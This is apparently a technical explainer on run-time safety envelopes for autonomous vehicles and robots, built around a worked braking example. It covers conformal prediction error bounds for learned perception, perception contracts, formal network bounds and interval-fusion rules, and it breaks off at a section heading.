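# Combining perception uncertainty and prior knowledge into a run-time safety envelope for autonomous systems

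## What a run-time safety envelope is and what goes into it

An autonomous vehicle, drone or robot chooses each action from an estimate of its surroundings, and that estimate always contains some error. A run-time safety envelope is the set of states and actions from which the system can still avoid harm, recomputed as the system operates. The state consists of the quantities that matter for safety, such as positions, speeds and distances. A check between the motion-planning software and the brakes, steering or motors blocks any action outside the envelope. The size of the envelope depends on the current sensor readings, with their errors, and on prior knowledge, which is everything known apart from those readings, such as maps, physical limits, traffic rules, earlier estimates and known fault rates.

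Military aviation already uses a mechanism of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a mechanism does not depend on who or what is flying, so the same design can protect an aircraft flown by a human pilot or by an unverified neural network.

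### Harm that the system can still avoid

A state can break no rule and be hopeless all the same. Hobbs and colleagues give the case of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it belongs to what they call the constraint set, the states that satisfy every safety rule at this instant. No brake can save it, so it does not belong to the safe set. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, state the difference formally. Given a constraint set C, a set S is safe if

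The set S is a subset of C, and from every state in S, some control signal keeps the trajectory inside S over the whole time horizon.

The second condition depends on the machine itself, so two cars with identical sensors but different brakes have different safe sets. Engineers would like the largest S that meets both conditions, but they can rarely compute it exactly. *Safe AI* (2022) therefore treats safety envelopes as under-approximations, which may exclude some safe states but must not include any unsafe ones.

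One example will serve from here to the end. A vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d. It needs 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². At speed v it covers 0.5v metres before the brakes act and v²/(2 · 5) = v²/10 metres while they do, so it stops in time if

0.5v + v²/10 ≤ d.

At 15 m/s the left side is 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m, and at 20 m/s it is 10 + 40 = 50 m. The safe set is every pair of distance and speed that satisfies the inequality. (All numbers in the example are illustrative. A real vehicle's braking depends on tyres, load, slope and road surface.)

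If designers assume that an obstacle might appear 30 m ahead, they might instead fix the speed limit at 15 m/s at design time. On a road with 50 m clear, that limit is 5 m/s lower than necessary. In fog, with only 10 m assured, the inequality allows 7.8 m/s, so the fixed limit is nearly twice what it should be. The envelope replaces the assumed distance with a measured one. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) similarly argues that static safety assurance for systems with neural networks, such as automated valet parking, can quickly become obsolete because its assumptions may stop holding once the system operates. The envelope still depends on design-time assumptions about reaction time and braking, and the braking assumption is false on an icy road.

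An envelope can also shrink when the vehicle has made no error. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, rebuild the perceived safe region at every sensor update and do not assume that it only grows. Newly observed free space enlarges it, while a newly detected obstacle or a blocked view can remove ground that previously counted as safe. Koopman (2020), in *Motion Metrics (Metrics Episode 7)*, gives the example of a car that is keeping exactly the right following distance when another driver cuts into the gap. He concludes that designers need rules for restoring safety as well as rules for keeping it. He also notes that caution restricts movement, as with a car that is perfectly safe because it never leaves the garage. Every envelope strikes some balance between safety and what he calls permissiveness, the freedom of movement left to the vehicle.

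### From sensor signal to permitted action

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) writes the first part of the chain as two functions. A perception module h turns the sensor signals generated in state x into an observation y, and a controller g computes the control input from y. The controller does not receive the true state x, so most of what an envelope adds to ordinary braking physics accounts for the difference between x and y.

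In the example, a camera, a lidar and a radar all report on the same obstacle. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar with radio waves. The camera produces an array of pixels, which a neural network turns into an estimate of the distance, say 42 m. The camera and its network together make one perception source. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that someone wrote down. The estimate alone is not enough to decide how fast the vehicle may go, because the obstacle might be nearer by an unknown amount. The next step is therefore to put an uncertainty bound around the estimate, an interval claimed to contain the true distance. The probability that the interval contains it is the bound's coverage, and the probability that it does not, written α, is the miss probability.

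| Source | Bound on d | Miss probability | Top speed on this bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | [30, 54] m | 5% | 15.0 m/s |
| Radar | [44, 52] m | 5% | 18.6 m/s |
| Lidar | [50, 58] m | 5% | 20.0 m/s |

The example uses a miss probability of 5% to keep the arithmetic readable, but that would be far too high for a real vehicle. For comparison, Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of 10⁻⁹ for "extremely improbable" failures in commercial aviation. Not every miss is dangerous here. If the obstacle is actually 60 m away, all three intervals are wrong, but the vehicle only drives more slowly than it could.

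The system then has to merge the three intervals and any prior knowledge it has into one bound on d. Several rules can do this, but they make different assumptions about the sources, and a poor choice can cause a collision. Suppose the system relies on the lidar and permits 20 m/s, but the obstacle is actually at 35 m, which is inside the camera's interval and outside the lidar's. The vehicle travels 10 m before it starts braking, which leaves 25 m to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

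From the combined bound the system computes the envelope by a worst-case rule. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) puts an uncertainty set around the current state and authorizes only those actions whose constraints hold throughout the set. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies the same rule to agents with a finite list of actions, with a case study of a system that guides aircraft along taxiways: an action passes only if it would be allowed for every state estimate in the predicted set. Written out, with U for the combined bound on the state and S for the safe set,

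envelope = all actions a such that, for every x in U, taking a in x leads to a state in S.

In the stopping example, the worst state in the interval is always its nearest point, so only the lower end of the bound on d determines the maximum speed. That maximum is 15 m/s when the combined lower end is 30 m and 20 m/s when it is 50 m.

The bound should also account for delay, and *Silent Failures in Physical AI* lists latency as one component of the uncertainty set. If a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, a distance measurement that is 0.1 s old overstates the gap by 2 m.

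The last components are the permitted action and the fallback. Wang and colleagues describe a safety filter as having three parts: a fallback policy that keeps the system in the safe set, a test of each action the planner proposes, and a rule for overriding actions that fail the test. If the planner outputs 18 m/s and the envelope's limit is 15 m/s, one kind of filter substitutes the closest permitted action, 15 m/s. Another kind doesn't intervene until the system reaches the boundary of the safe set, then switches entirely to the fallback policy. This restricts the planner least in principle, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can produce jerky motion when the planner keeps driving the system back to the boundary.

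A fallback is a simpler action or controller for use when the normal one is no longer shown to be safe. For a road vehicle, the obvious choice is to brake to a stop. The system must look far enough ahead to keep the fallback available. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) shows that a filter that relies on braking needs a look-ahead longer than the stopping time under maximum braking. In the example, the stopping time, including reaction time, is 3.5 s at 15 m/s and 4.5 s at 20 m/s. Kim and colleagues reserve the term "backup policy" for a manoeuvre that provably ends in a set of states where the system can stay safe indefinitely. Braking to a stop qualifies if the vehicle ends up in front of a stationary obstacle, but may not in the fast lane of a motorway.

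From here on, a monitor means a component that checks during operation whether an assumption or bound still holds and can trigger the switch to the fallback. It has to act early. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls for intervention before the safety margins run out, with allowance for delays in sensing, computing and actuation.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Kim and colleagues state openly that their guarantee depends on the perceived safe region being valid, and they assume that someone else has built that region conservatively. Other work on filters makes a similar assumption, so the kind of claim a bound expresses matters a great deal.

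Some bounds are certain if their premises are true. If an obstacle cannot move faster than 2 m/s, then half a second after a measurement it is within 1 m of where it was. The positions it could have reached by then form its reachable set, which does not involve probabilities. But the premise can be false. Koopman mentions the common assumption that the car in front will not brake harder than 1 g, and a bound based on this assumption can fail if the car does.

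Perception bounds are usually probabilistic. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) considers a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 m, with at most 1 m of error along the road, and concludes that current perception systems cannot meet it "with 'probability 1'". An envelope built on probabilistic bounds is probabilistic too. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances associated with the company Mobileye. It uses "envelope" for the region that must stay clear, so a larger envelope is stricter. Its method caps the probability that the vehicle applies a smaller envelope than a fully informed observer would draw. Someone has to choose the cap, as no formula supplies it. In a simulated highway merge, the choice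 of cap allowed safety to be traded against performance.

Random error and ignorance have different remedies. If a radar's readings scatter independently with a standard deviation of 2 m, the mean of 16 readings of an unchanging distance has a standard deviation of only 0.5 m. But if a mounting fault makes every reading 3 m too long, averaging does not remove the error. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, point out that the international guide to measurement uncertainty requires engineers to assess both random and systematic effects, and they want the same done for every perception task. They list seven influences on a learned perception source. Two of them, sensor properties and the difficulty of the scene, are familiar from ordinary measurement. The other five have more to do with what people or the model do not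 know: a vague concept (such as who counts as a pedestrian), gaps in the development scenarios, labelling mistakes, doubt about what the model has learned, and doubt about whether operation resembles training.

More data of the same kind does little to reduce ignorance. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that calibrating probabilities alone cannot resolve uncertainty that comes from missing variables, omitted relations or a wrong model structure. For example, a network's 95% intervals may have proved accurate on dry roads by day but not on wet roads at night. Such a difference between operating conditions and training or calibration conditions is called a distribution shift, and it can make a stated α wrong without changing the system's output.

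The third distinction is between a wrong value and a missed object. The camera reports the interval [30, 54] m only because the network detected the obstacle. If the network had missed it and no other source had detected it, the stopping rule would apply to the next object on the road. If that object were 120 m away, the envelope would permit 32 m/s towards an obstacle at 50 m. Despite its name, the miss probability α does not cover this case, since it concerns only the intervals that a source reports. Repeated frames also help less than they would if detection failures were independent. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), which models failed detections with a separate probability, observes that an unsafe region hard to detect at one time step is likely to be hard to detect at the next. With a 10% chance of failure per frame, the probability of three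 failures in a row is 0.1% if they are independent, but it can be close to 10% if one lasting cause, such as a dark coat at night, is responsible for all three.

Detecting an object that does not exist mostly causes needless braking. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports a criterion for identifying dangerous errors, which compares the control actions considered safe under the tested perception system with those considered safe under a reference system. An action considered safe only under the tested system is a potential safety risk. This criterion identifies missed obstacles as dangerous, along with overestimated distances that let the vehicle drive too fast.

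### Why learned perception is harder to bound

With an envelope, engineers don't have to verify the planner, because the filter catches the planner's bad proposals whatever their cause. They still have to verify perception, because the filter relies on the perception output and will pass a fatal action as safe if that output is wrong beyond its bound. Koopman makes this distinction too in a 2019 talk abstract on the same site, saying that deterministic envelope checks might make planning safe, but that validating perception based on machine learning will be more problematic.

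The maker of a conventional range sensor can usually state its range, resolution and noise level, and the conditions under which they hold. A network that recognises pedestrians comes with no equivalent statement. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" and answer that people can only partly define such categories in writing and need examples for the rest. That is why developers train a network. But ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, assumes a complete specification against which engineers can verify each stage of the design.

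A training set cannot replace a specification, which covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many. The training set is finite, and nobody can guarantee that it is representative. Even a representative set may contain few dangerous situations, because they are rare. Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much a missing specification or an unreadable model matters by going through the software methods that ISO 26262 recommends and weighting each by the strength of the recommendation. If there is no specification but engineers can read the model's workings, about half of the verification and testing methods still apply. If there is a specification but the model is unreadable, only about a quarter of the verification methods apply, though nearly all the testing methods do. A deep network for pedestrian detection typically lacks a specification and is also unreadable. The fractions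 are best taken as a rough indication, because they depend on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgement of which methods apply.

A perception network differs from a conventional sensor in degree. Fog degrades a lidar too, and lidar or radar software may contain learned parts. But engineers have a physical account of how a conventional sensor fails, so they can work out an error bound for conditions that nobody has tested. They have no such account for the network, so developers must rely on its errors on calibration data, which are examples with known true values kept out of training. Conformal prediction uses these errors to construct intervals that contain the true value at a chosen rate, provided that new data resemble the calibration data.

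## Bounding the error of one learned perception source

In the stopping example, the camera's interval of [30, 54] m is an estimate of 42 m plus or minus 12 m. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used form of conformal prediction, computes the 12 m from the network's errors on calibration data.

### From past errors to an interval

"Split" refers to dividing the data between training and calibration. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls the technique distribution-free and model-agnostic, meaning that it assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution or how the network works. The bound is valid even if the network is inaccurate, but it will be wide.

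Every calibration example yields a score, a number that grows with the error. For a distance, the obvious score is the absolute difference between the estimate and the true value. Suppose there are k calibration scores, and let s be the score of the next image in operation. Nobody can compute s, because the true distance is unknown, but its rank is predictable. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, start from exchangeability, the condition that the order of the k + 1 scores carries no information. Under it, s is equally likely to be the smallest of them, the largest, or anything in between, so

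P(s is among the r smallest) = r/(k + 1).

Now sort the k calibration scores and let q be the r-th smallest. The new score is at most q exactly when it is among the r smallest of all k + 1 (ties can only help). For a coverage of at least 1 − α, r/(k + 1) must be at least 1 − α, and the smallest whole number that achieves this is

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With q taken at that rank,

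P(|estimate − true distance| ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

In a small example, 19 calibration images have these errors in metres, sorted: 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7, 3.1, 3.6, 4.2, 4.7, 5.3, 6.0, 6.6, 7.3, 8.1, 8.9, 9.8, 10.7 and 12.0. The camera then reports 42 m.

| α | Rank r | q | Interval | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 8.9 m | [33.1, 50.9] m | 15.9 m/s |
| 10% | 18 | 10.7 m | [31.3, 52.7] m | 15.4 m/s |
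| 5% | 19 | 12.0 m | [30, 54] m | 15.0 m/s |
| 1% | 20 | none | unbounded | 0 m/s |

In the last row, q would be the 20th smallest of 19 numbers, which doesn't exist, so the rule sets q to infinity. A vehicle that relied on the camera alone could then not move. A finite bound at a 1% miss probability needs at least 99 calibration examples, and the lower probabilities required for real vehicles need far more.

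Only the lower end of the interval limits the speed, so engineers could instead score the signed difference, estimate minus true distance, and bound overestimates alone. If the two largest errors in the list were underestimates, the largest overestimate would be 9.8 m. The lower end would then rise to 32.2 m and the top speed to 15.6 m/s, at the same α. Engineers have to choose the score before they look at the calibration errors, because trying several and keeping the most favourable one invalidates the argument from ranks.

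Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perceive With Confidence* that the guarantee also averages over calibration sets. A system in service has only one such set, and its errors may be unusually small. If the examples are independent and q is the largest of 19 errors, the average coverage is 95%, but one calibration set in ten gives true coverage below 88.6%, and one in a hundred gives less than 78.5%. Calibrating at a smaller α than the target corrects for this. Dixit and colleagues chose theirs so that 99% of calibration sets would reach the coverage they wanted. With their 400 examples and a target of 15% misses, that α is about 11%.

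### One moment or a whole run

The bound so far applies to a single image. A vehicle that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, and if each has a 1% chance of a miss, the expected number of misses is 360. The union bound limits the probability of at least one miss to the sum of the separate probabilities. That sum is also 360, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. Depending on how the misses cluster, the true probability could be as low as 1%, if they fill 1% of hours and never occur in the others, or almost 100%, if they are independent.

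The union bound keeps the total for the hour at 1% if each decision misses with a probability of at most 1%/36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. The rank formula then gives a finite q only with about 3.6 million or more calibration examples. These examples would have to be individually exchangeable, and consecutive video frames are not. The resulting bounds are also too wide for practical planning over long horizons, according to Geng and colleagues.

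The better approach is to score whole runs. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) treats the complete sequence of errors in a run as one sample. In the stopping example, the score of a calibration run would be its largest error at any moment:

score of run j = maximum over all t of |error at time t in run j|.

Applying the same rank formula to these scores gives a q that, with probability at least 1 − α, bounds the error at every sampling time of the next run. Errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, because only the runs need to be exchangeable. For a 1% miss probability over an hour, 99 one-hour runs are enough for a finite bound. They contain 3.56 million frames, nearly as many as the union bound requires, but 99 drives are far easier to collect than 3.6 million separate situations.

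The largest error in an hour is larger than the error at a typical moment. If the error bound grew from 12 m to 20 m, a camera reading of 42 m would guarantee only 22 m of clear road, and the top speed would fall from 15 to 12.5 m/s. The guarantee also covers only one run of the calibrated length, so over ten such hours in a row the total miss probability rises back to as much as 10%. Calibration also requires knowing the true state throughout every run, which limits the method to settings where a test track, a motion-capture system or a simulator supplies it.

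A large error at a single time step can set q for the entire run. Some methods therefore give each time step its own weight, chosen using separate runs, so that steps with typically large errors get a wide bound and the rest get a narrow one. This works if the large errors always occur at the same point in the run.

### Where the average hides the hard cases

Suppose 90% of images come from clear days and 10% from rainy nights. A bound that covers 99% of the clear images and 59% of the rainy ones has an overall coverage of 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. This satisfies a 95% conformal guarantee, but the bound fails on 41% of the rainy images. Scoring whole runs does not fix this, because the runs where the bound fails may all be rainy ones.

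The direct answer is to calibrate separately for each kind of situation. Geng and colleagues do this by the state of the vehicle. Perception errors, they argue, often depend more on where a system is and what it is doing than on how long it has been running: a camera image blurs at high speed, and lidar pulses reflect badly at certain angles to a wall. Their method divides the state space into M regions and gives region i its own bound ηᵢ and its own miss probability αᵢ. The score of a run in that region is the largest error that occurred while the system was there. Runs that never enter a region contribute no scores to it, so easy runs cannot dilute the errors of hard ones. If the αᵢ add up to α, the union bound gives

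P(at every t, |error at t| ≤ ηᵢ for the region i that contains the state) ≥ 1 − α.

This time the union bound sums over a handful of regions rather than thousands of time steps, so it adds little conservatism. A genetic algorithm places the boundaries between regions. It generates many random divisions, keeps the better half, then recombines and alters them over 100 generations. The runs it uses are kept out of the final calibration, for the same reason that engineers must fix a score in advance.

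The main test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from images. Geng and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps with blurred images, which the network had not seen in training. They used half the runs to compute error bounds with a target coverage of 95% and the other half for testing. They then used reachability analysis to compute the set of states the car could reach at each step if the errors stayed within these bounds. Smaller sets mean less needless caution. They compared their method with one that varies the bound by time step.

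| Mountain Car | Total size of reachable sets | Test coverage | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 95.3% | 100 h |
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 h |
| Best time-based bound | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 h |

With seven regions, the reachable sets were a fifth smaller than under the best time-based bound, but the analysis took five times as long. With two or three regions, the method did worse than the simpler one. In a second study, where a one-tenth-scale racing car took a corner using lidar, the sets were only slightly smaller (2.456 m² against 2.469 m²). The state-dependent bounds let the analysis verify a gap of 21 cm to the nearest wall, compared with just under 20 cm for the time-based bounds. The state-dependent bounds were still somewhat conservative, with 97.5% coverage for a target of 95%, which Geng and colleagues attribute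 to the union bound over regions.

The long verification times are less of an obstacle than they look, because the analysis is done before deployment and the bounds used in operation are a table with one number per region. A bigger limitation is that the regions capture only difficulties that vary with the chosen state variables. Mountain Car's regions are ranges of position, so its table would average over a condition like rain at night, just as a single bound would. The blur in the experiment does not contradict this, since the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs.

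A planner can also use such a table to choose its route. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a trajectory and a controller that tolerates the state-dependent error. In a test environment with light and dark zones, it steered through the zone where perception was accurate. On a small-scale racing task, it stayed safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method. The safety guarantee is hard, but it depends on the error bound being valid.

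### Perceive With Confidence: enlarging the boxes

Whole-run calibration has a weakness because using the bound changes how the system behaves. Engineers record calibration runs with some planner and compute a bound from them. Once the planner uses that bound, the system keeps more distance from obstacles, takes other routes and observes its surroundings from other angles, so the new runs no longer resemble the calibration runs. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift, and their 2024 method addresses it by making the score independent of the planner.

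Dixit and colleagues used a four-legged robot that had to cross a room full of chairs. A pretrained network, 3DETR, drew three-dimensional boxes around the chairs it detected. They ran the network from 2,000 fixed sample positions in each of 400 simulated rooms. A room's score was the smallest distance by which every predicted box had to grow on each side for the boxes to cover all the visible chairs from every position. Chairs that the network missed also counted, because a neighbouring box had to grow to cover them. Applied to the 400 scores, the rank formula gave an enlargement of 0.75 m per side to cover the chairs in 85% of new rooms.

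Adding 0.75 m around every chair would block most paths in a room 8 m across. However, the guarantee holds for all positions in a room at once, so in 85% of rooms, every enlarged box drawn from any position contains its chair. The robot can therefore keep only the overlap between the occupied areas from successive views, which shrinks the blocked area within a few steps without raising the probability of error. If each view had a separate 85% guarantee, the probability of a miss would grow with every intersection.

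In 100 new simulated rooms the robot had no collisions, though it reached its goal slightly less often than under the alternatives. The most telling comparison was with an otherwise similar calibration that averaged errors over positions and did not take the worst. It produced an enlargement of only 0.05 m. In 54% of rooms its map marked part of a chair as free space, where the target allowed 15%. When Dixit and colleagues made the planner head more directly for the goal, that rate rose to 64%, compared with a rise from 0% to 2% for their own method. (Collisions under the averaged calibration fell at the same time, from 14% to 2%, so many of these mistakes did no harm.)

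The team then tested the real robot in 30 layouts with chairs it had never seen, using 0.73 m from the simulated calibration. It was safe in 90% of the layouts, whereas under the averaged calibration it hit a chair in half of them. With only 30 trials, a robot whose true safety rate was 80% would do at least this well about one time in eight, so the experiment supports the 85% assurance but doesn't confirm it. The assurance doesn't cover moving obstacles or anything hidden from view, and the planner has to account for hidden obstacles by treating unseen space as possibly occupied.

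Dixit and colleagues also tried retraining the network on some of the 400 rooms before calibrating on the rest. An even split gave an enlargement of 0.64 m. With 300 rooms for training and only 100 for calibration, the enlargement grew to 0.93 m despite the extra training data, and the share of rooms in which the robot reached its goal dropped from 94% to 76%. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies the same general idea of enlarging a shape, scaling up a predicted ellipsoid until it contains every measured point of the obstacle.

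### Perception contracts and their preimages

Conformal prediction starts from the errors a network makes and leaves it to the controller to cope with them. A perception contract starts from the other end, with the errors that the controller can survive. It is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of outputs that the perception software may give there. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra define it by two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states that the system can remain in with perfect perception. Then M must satisfy

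- conformance: for every x in R and every environment considered, the actual output lies in M(x);
- correctness: for every x in R and every output in M(x), the controller's response keeps the system in R.

A more cautious controller makes the contract easier to meet. In the stopping example, suppose the controller drives at the top speed that its distance reading allows. At true distance d this is safe only if the reading is no more than d, so correctness limits M(d) to [0, d], and a camera that ever overestimates the distance does not conform. If the controller subtracts 12 m from each reading before it sets the speed, correctness holds for the larger set [0, d + 12], and the camera conforms as long as it never overestimates by more than 12 m.

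Engineers can often prove correctness because it involves the controller and the vehicle's motion, which they can describe in equations, but they have only data to support conformance, which involves the network. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that proofs built on such simplified models of perception hold only under rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors. They propose a method that validates the perception model offline as part of the same argument.

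There is a practical difficulty as well. To look up M(x), the system would need the true state x, and in operation it has only the output y. It needs the map in reverse, the preimage:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x).

If the software conforms to the contract, the true state is always in M⁻¹(y), by definition, so the preimage can serve as the uncertainty bound in the envelope formula. The preimage is also the right way to use a state-dependent error bound. Looking up the bound at the reading would be a mistake, because the true distance may lie in a different region with a larger error. Suppose the camera's error is at most 4 m when the obstacle is nearer than 35 m and at most 12 m otherwise, and the reading is 42 m. An obstacle nearer than 35 m could produce a reading of at most 39 m, so the obstacle must be at 35 m or beyond, and the preimage is [35, 54] m. The top speed rises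 from 15.0 to 16.4 m/s.

The preimage takes one line of arithmetic for a distance and two error levels, but it is hard to compute for a real perception system. Miao, Darir and Mitra approximated it with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables rather than fixed numbers. They trained the network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs, collected in three hours of simulated driving. Querying it repeatedly with the same y gives a range of states, which they used as M⁻¹(y). Their method discards the states outside R and picks the riskiest of the rest, such as the state with the shortest gap to the car in front. The controller then acts as if that state were the true one. This preserves safety if the perception conforms and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

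The tests used the driving simulator CARLA. A car had to keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead, using one network to detect that car and another to detect the lane markings. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With the networks, only the nine clear-weather scenarios ended safely, and the car crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 and in all nine clear-weather scenarios. Corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, which served as the baseline because the uncorrected runs that ended in a crash or off the lane had no useful completion time.

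Miao, Darir and Mitra examined the logs of the 12 failures and found that the true state had at some point been outside the approximated preimage. On test data the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time, and the theorem gives no guarantee when this conformance fails. They add that any method that learns the preimage from data will face the same problem. The scatter from a Bayesian network has no coverage guarantee. A conformal step could add one by enlarging the scatter until it covers a chosen share of whole calibration runs.

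Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one of the three controllers and none with another, although all three had the same perception software and the same weather. Seven failures were on the left-hand curve. Whether a bad estimate leads to an accident seems to depend a good deal on how the controller steers and which views it gets as a result. This fits the logic of contracts, in which the acceptable error depends partly on the controller.

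### Formal bounds on the network's output

The methods so far treat the network as a black box and learn its errors from examples. Because the network is a known mathematical function, we can also prove facts about it by analysis. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts with an image and a limit on how far each pixel may deviate. It computes an interval for each neuron in turn, from the pixels to the output, then tightens the important intervals by solving optimization problems over a few layers at a time. The final interval contains every output the network could give for any permitted deviation, including the worst one an attacker could choose, so the guarantee involves no α.

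They demonstrated this on small networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even, with pixels allowed to change by ±0.01. For one network, whose outputs ranged over [−0.09, 1.19], the proven bound on the output change averaged about ±0.1 over 100 images and was at worst −0.25 to +0.29. For another version, with an output range of about 30, the worst case was −4.88 to +2.90. Wang, Huang and colleagues suspect that much of this width comes from approximations in the analysis. Separately, they checked a controlled electric motor whose speed and current had to stay within ±0.5. They could verify one of the controllers for estimation errors of up to 0.05, but not for 0.1. They did not combine the digit networks and the motor into one system, citing current limits on examples and efficiency. Proving a bound around one image is already difficult, and proving one for all possible images at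 once is NP-hard. The methods they cite for the latter handle only small, simple networks.

The proof assumes that the network's estimate is exactly right on the undisturbed image, so it leaves out an error that can be larger than the one it bounds. Suppose a network reports 60 m for an obstacle that is really at 42 m, on an undisturbed image. The analysis could correctly prove that no small disturbance moves the output outside [59.5, 60.5] m, but the vehicle could still hit the obstacle because the estimate is 18 m too high.

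Limits on individual pixels also fail to capture many real disturbances, according to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025). A small turn of the camera changes many pixels by a large amount, even though only its angle has changed. The paper models the image as a function of the state, bounds the geometric change, and uses that bound to compute the states that the system can reach. This requires a mathematical description of how a scene becomes an image, which is easier to write for a simple benchmark than for a wet street at night.

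Formal and statistical bounds can be added because each covers an error that the other does not. The total error is at most the network's error on the clean image plus the change in its output caused by the disturbance. If conformal calibration on clean images gives an error bound of 12 m with a 5% miss probability, and formal analysis proves that the disturbance adds at most 0.5 m, the camera's bound is 12.5 m on either side, with the same miss probability.

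## Combining bounds as sets

In the stopping example, the camera, radar and lidar each supply an interval for the distance d to the obstacle: [30, 54] m, [44, 52] m and [50, 58] m, each with a miss probability of 5%. The simplest way to merge them is to treat the intervals as sets and keep the distances that enough of them contain. How many is enough depends on how many sources the designer assumes to be right. (All the rules presuppose that the intervals describe the same obstacle.)

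### How many sources have to be right

The intersection keeps only the distances that every interval contains, so it contains the true distance if every source is right. The camera and lidar intervals intersect in [50, 54] m, which permits a top speed of 20 m/s. The union keeps every distance that at least one interval contains, so it contains the true distance if at least one source is right. The union of intervals that don't overlap can have a gap, so it is often simpler to use the enclosing interval, which runs from the lowest endpoint to the highest. For the camera and lidar, the enclosing interval is [30, 58] m, which lowers the top speed to 15 m/s.

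A third rule works even if up to a fixed number of sources are wrong. It comes from *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), a report on process-control programs that have to keep working when a sensor fails. Computers use a refined version to choose among time servers when setting their clocks. The designer picks f, the maximum number of sources that can be wrong at once. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) defines the result as the smallest interval that contains all the intersections of n − f of the n intervals. If at most f sources are wrong, at least n − f are right, so the true value lies in one of those intersections and therefore in the result.

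With three sources and f = 1, the pairs intersect in [44, 52] m (camera and radar), [50, 54] m (camera and lidar) and [50, 52] m (radar and lidar). The smallest interval containing all three is [44, 54] m, which permits a speed of about 18.6 m/s. Software can find this interval without forming the pairs. It sorts the six endpoints and goes through them from nearest to farthest, adding one to a count where an interval begins and subtracting one where an interval ends. The count first reaches 2 at 44 m and drops below 2 for the last time at 54 m. With f = 0 the same program computes the intersection, and with f = n − 1 it computes the enclosing interval.

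Suppose the obstacle is at 46 m, so only the lidar is wrong. Under the intersection rule, the vehicle drives at 20 m/s, needs 50 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Under Marzullo's rule, it stops in time. But if the obstacle is at 35 m, as in the earlier collision example, the radar is wrong as well and the assumption f = 1 is false. Under Marzullo's rule, the vehicle then drives at 18.6 m/s and hits the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s. Only the enclosing interval would have prevented this collision.

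Marzullo's rule also poses a problem for control, because a tiny change in one reading can change the result a lot. Suppose the lidar is badly wrong and reports [22, 30.1] m. Its interval just overlaps the camera's, so the combined interval is [30, 52] m and the top speed is 15 m/s. If the lidar interval moves 0.2 m nearer, to [21.8, 29.9] m, it no longer overlaps the camera's. The combined interval becomes [44, 52] m, and the top speed jumps to 18.6 m/s even though the lidar now places the obstacle slightly closer.

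A variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, which *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* also describes, avoids the jump. It takes the (f + 1)-th largest of the lower ends and the (f + 1)-th smallest of the upper ends. In the faulty-lidar case the lower ends are 44, 30 and 22 m, so the second largest is 30 m, both before and after the shift. Neither end of the result can move further than the readings do. The variant's interval always contains Marzullo's and is sometimes wider, but with the original three readings both are [44, 54] m.

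### Miss probabilities under any dependence

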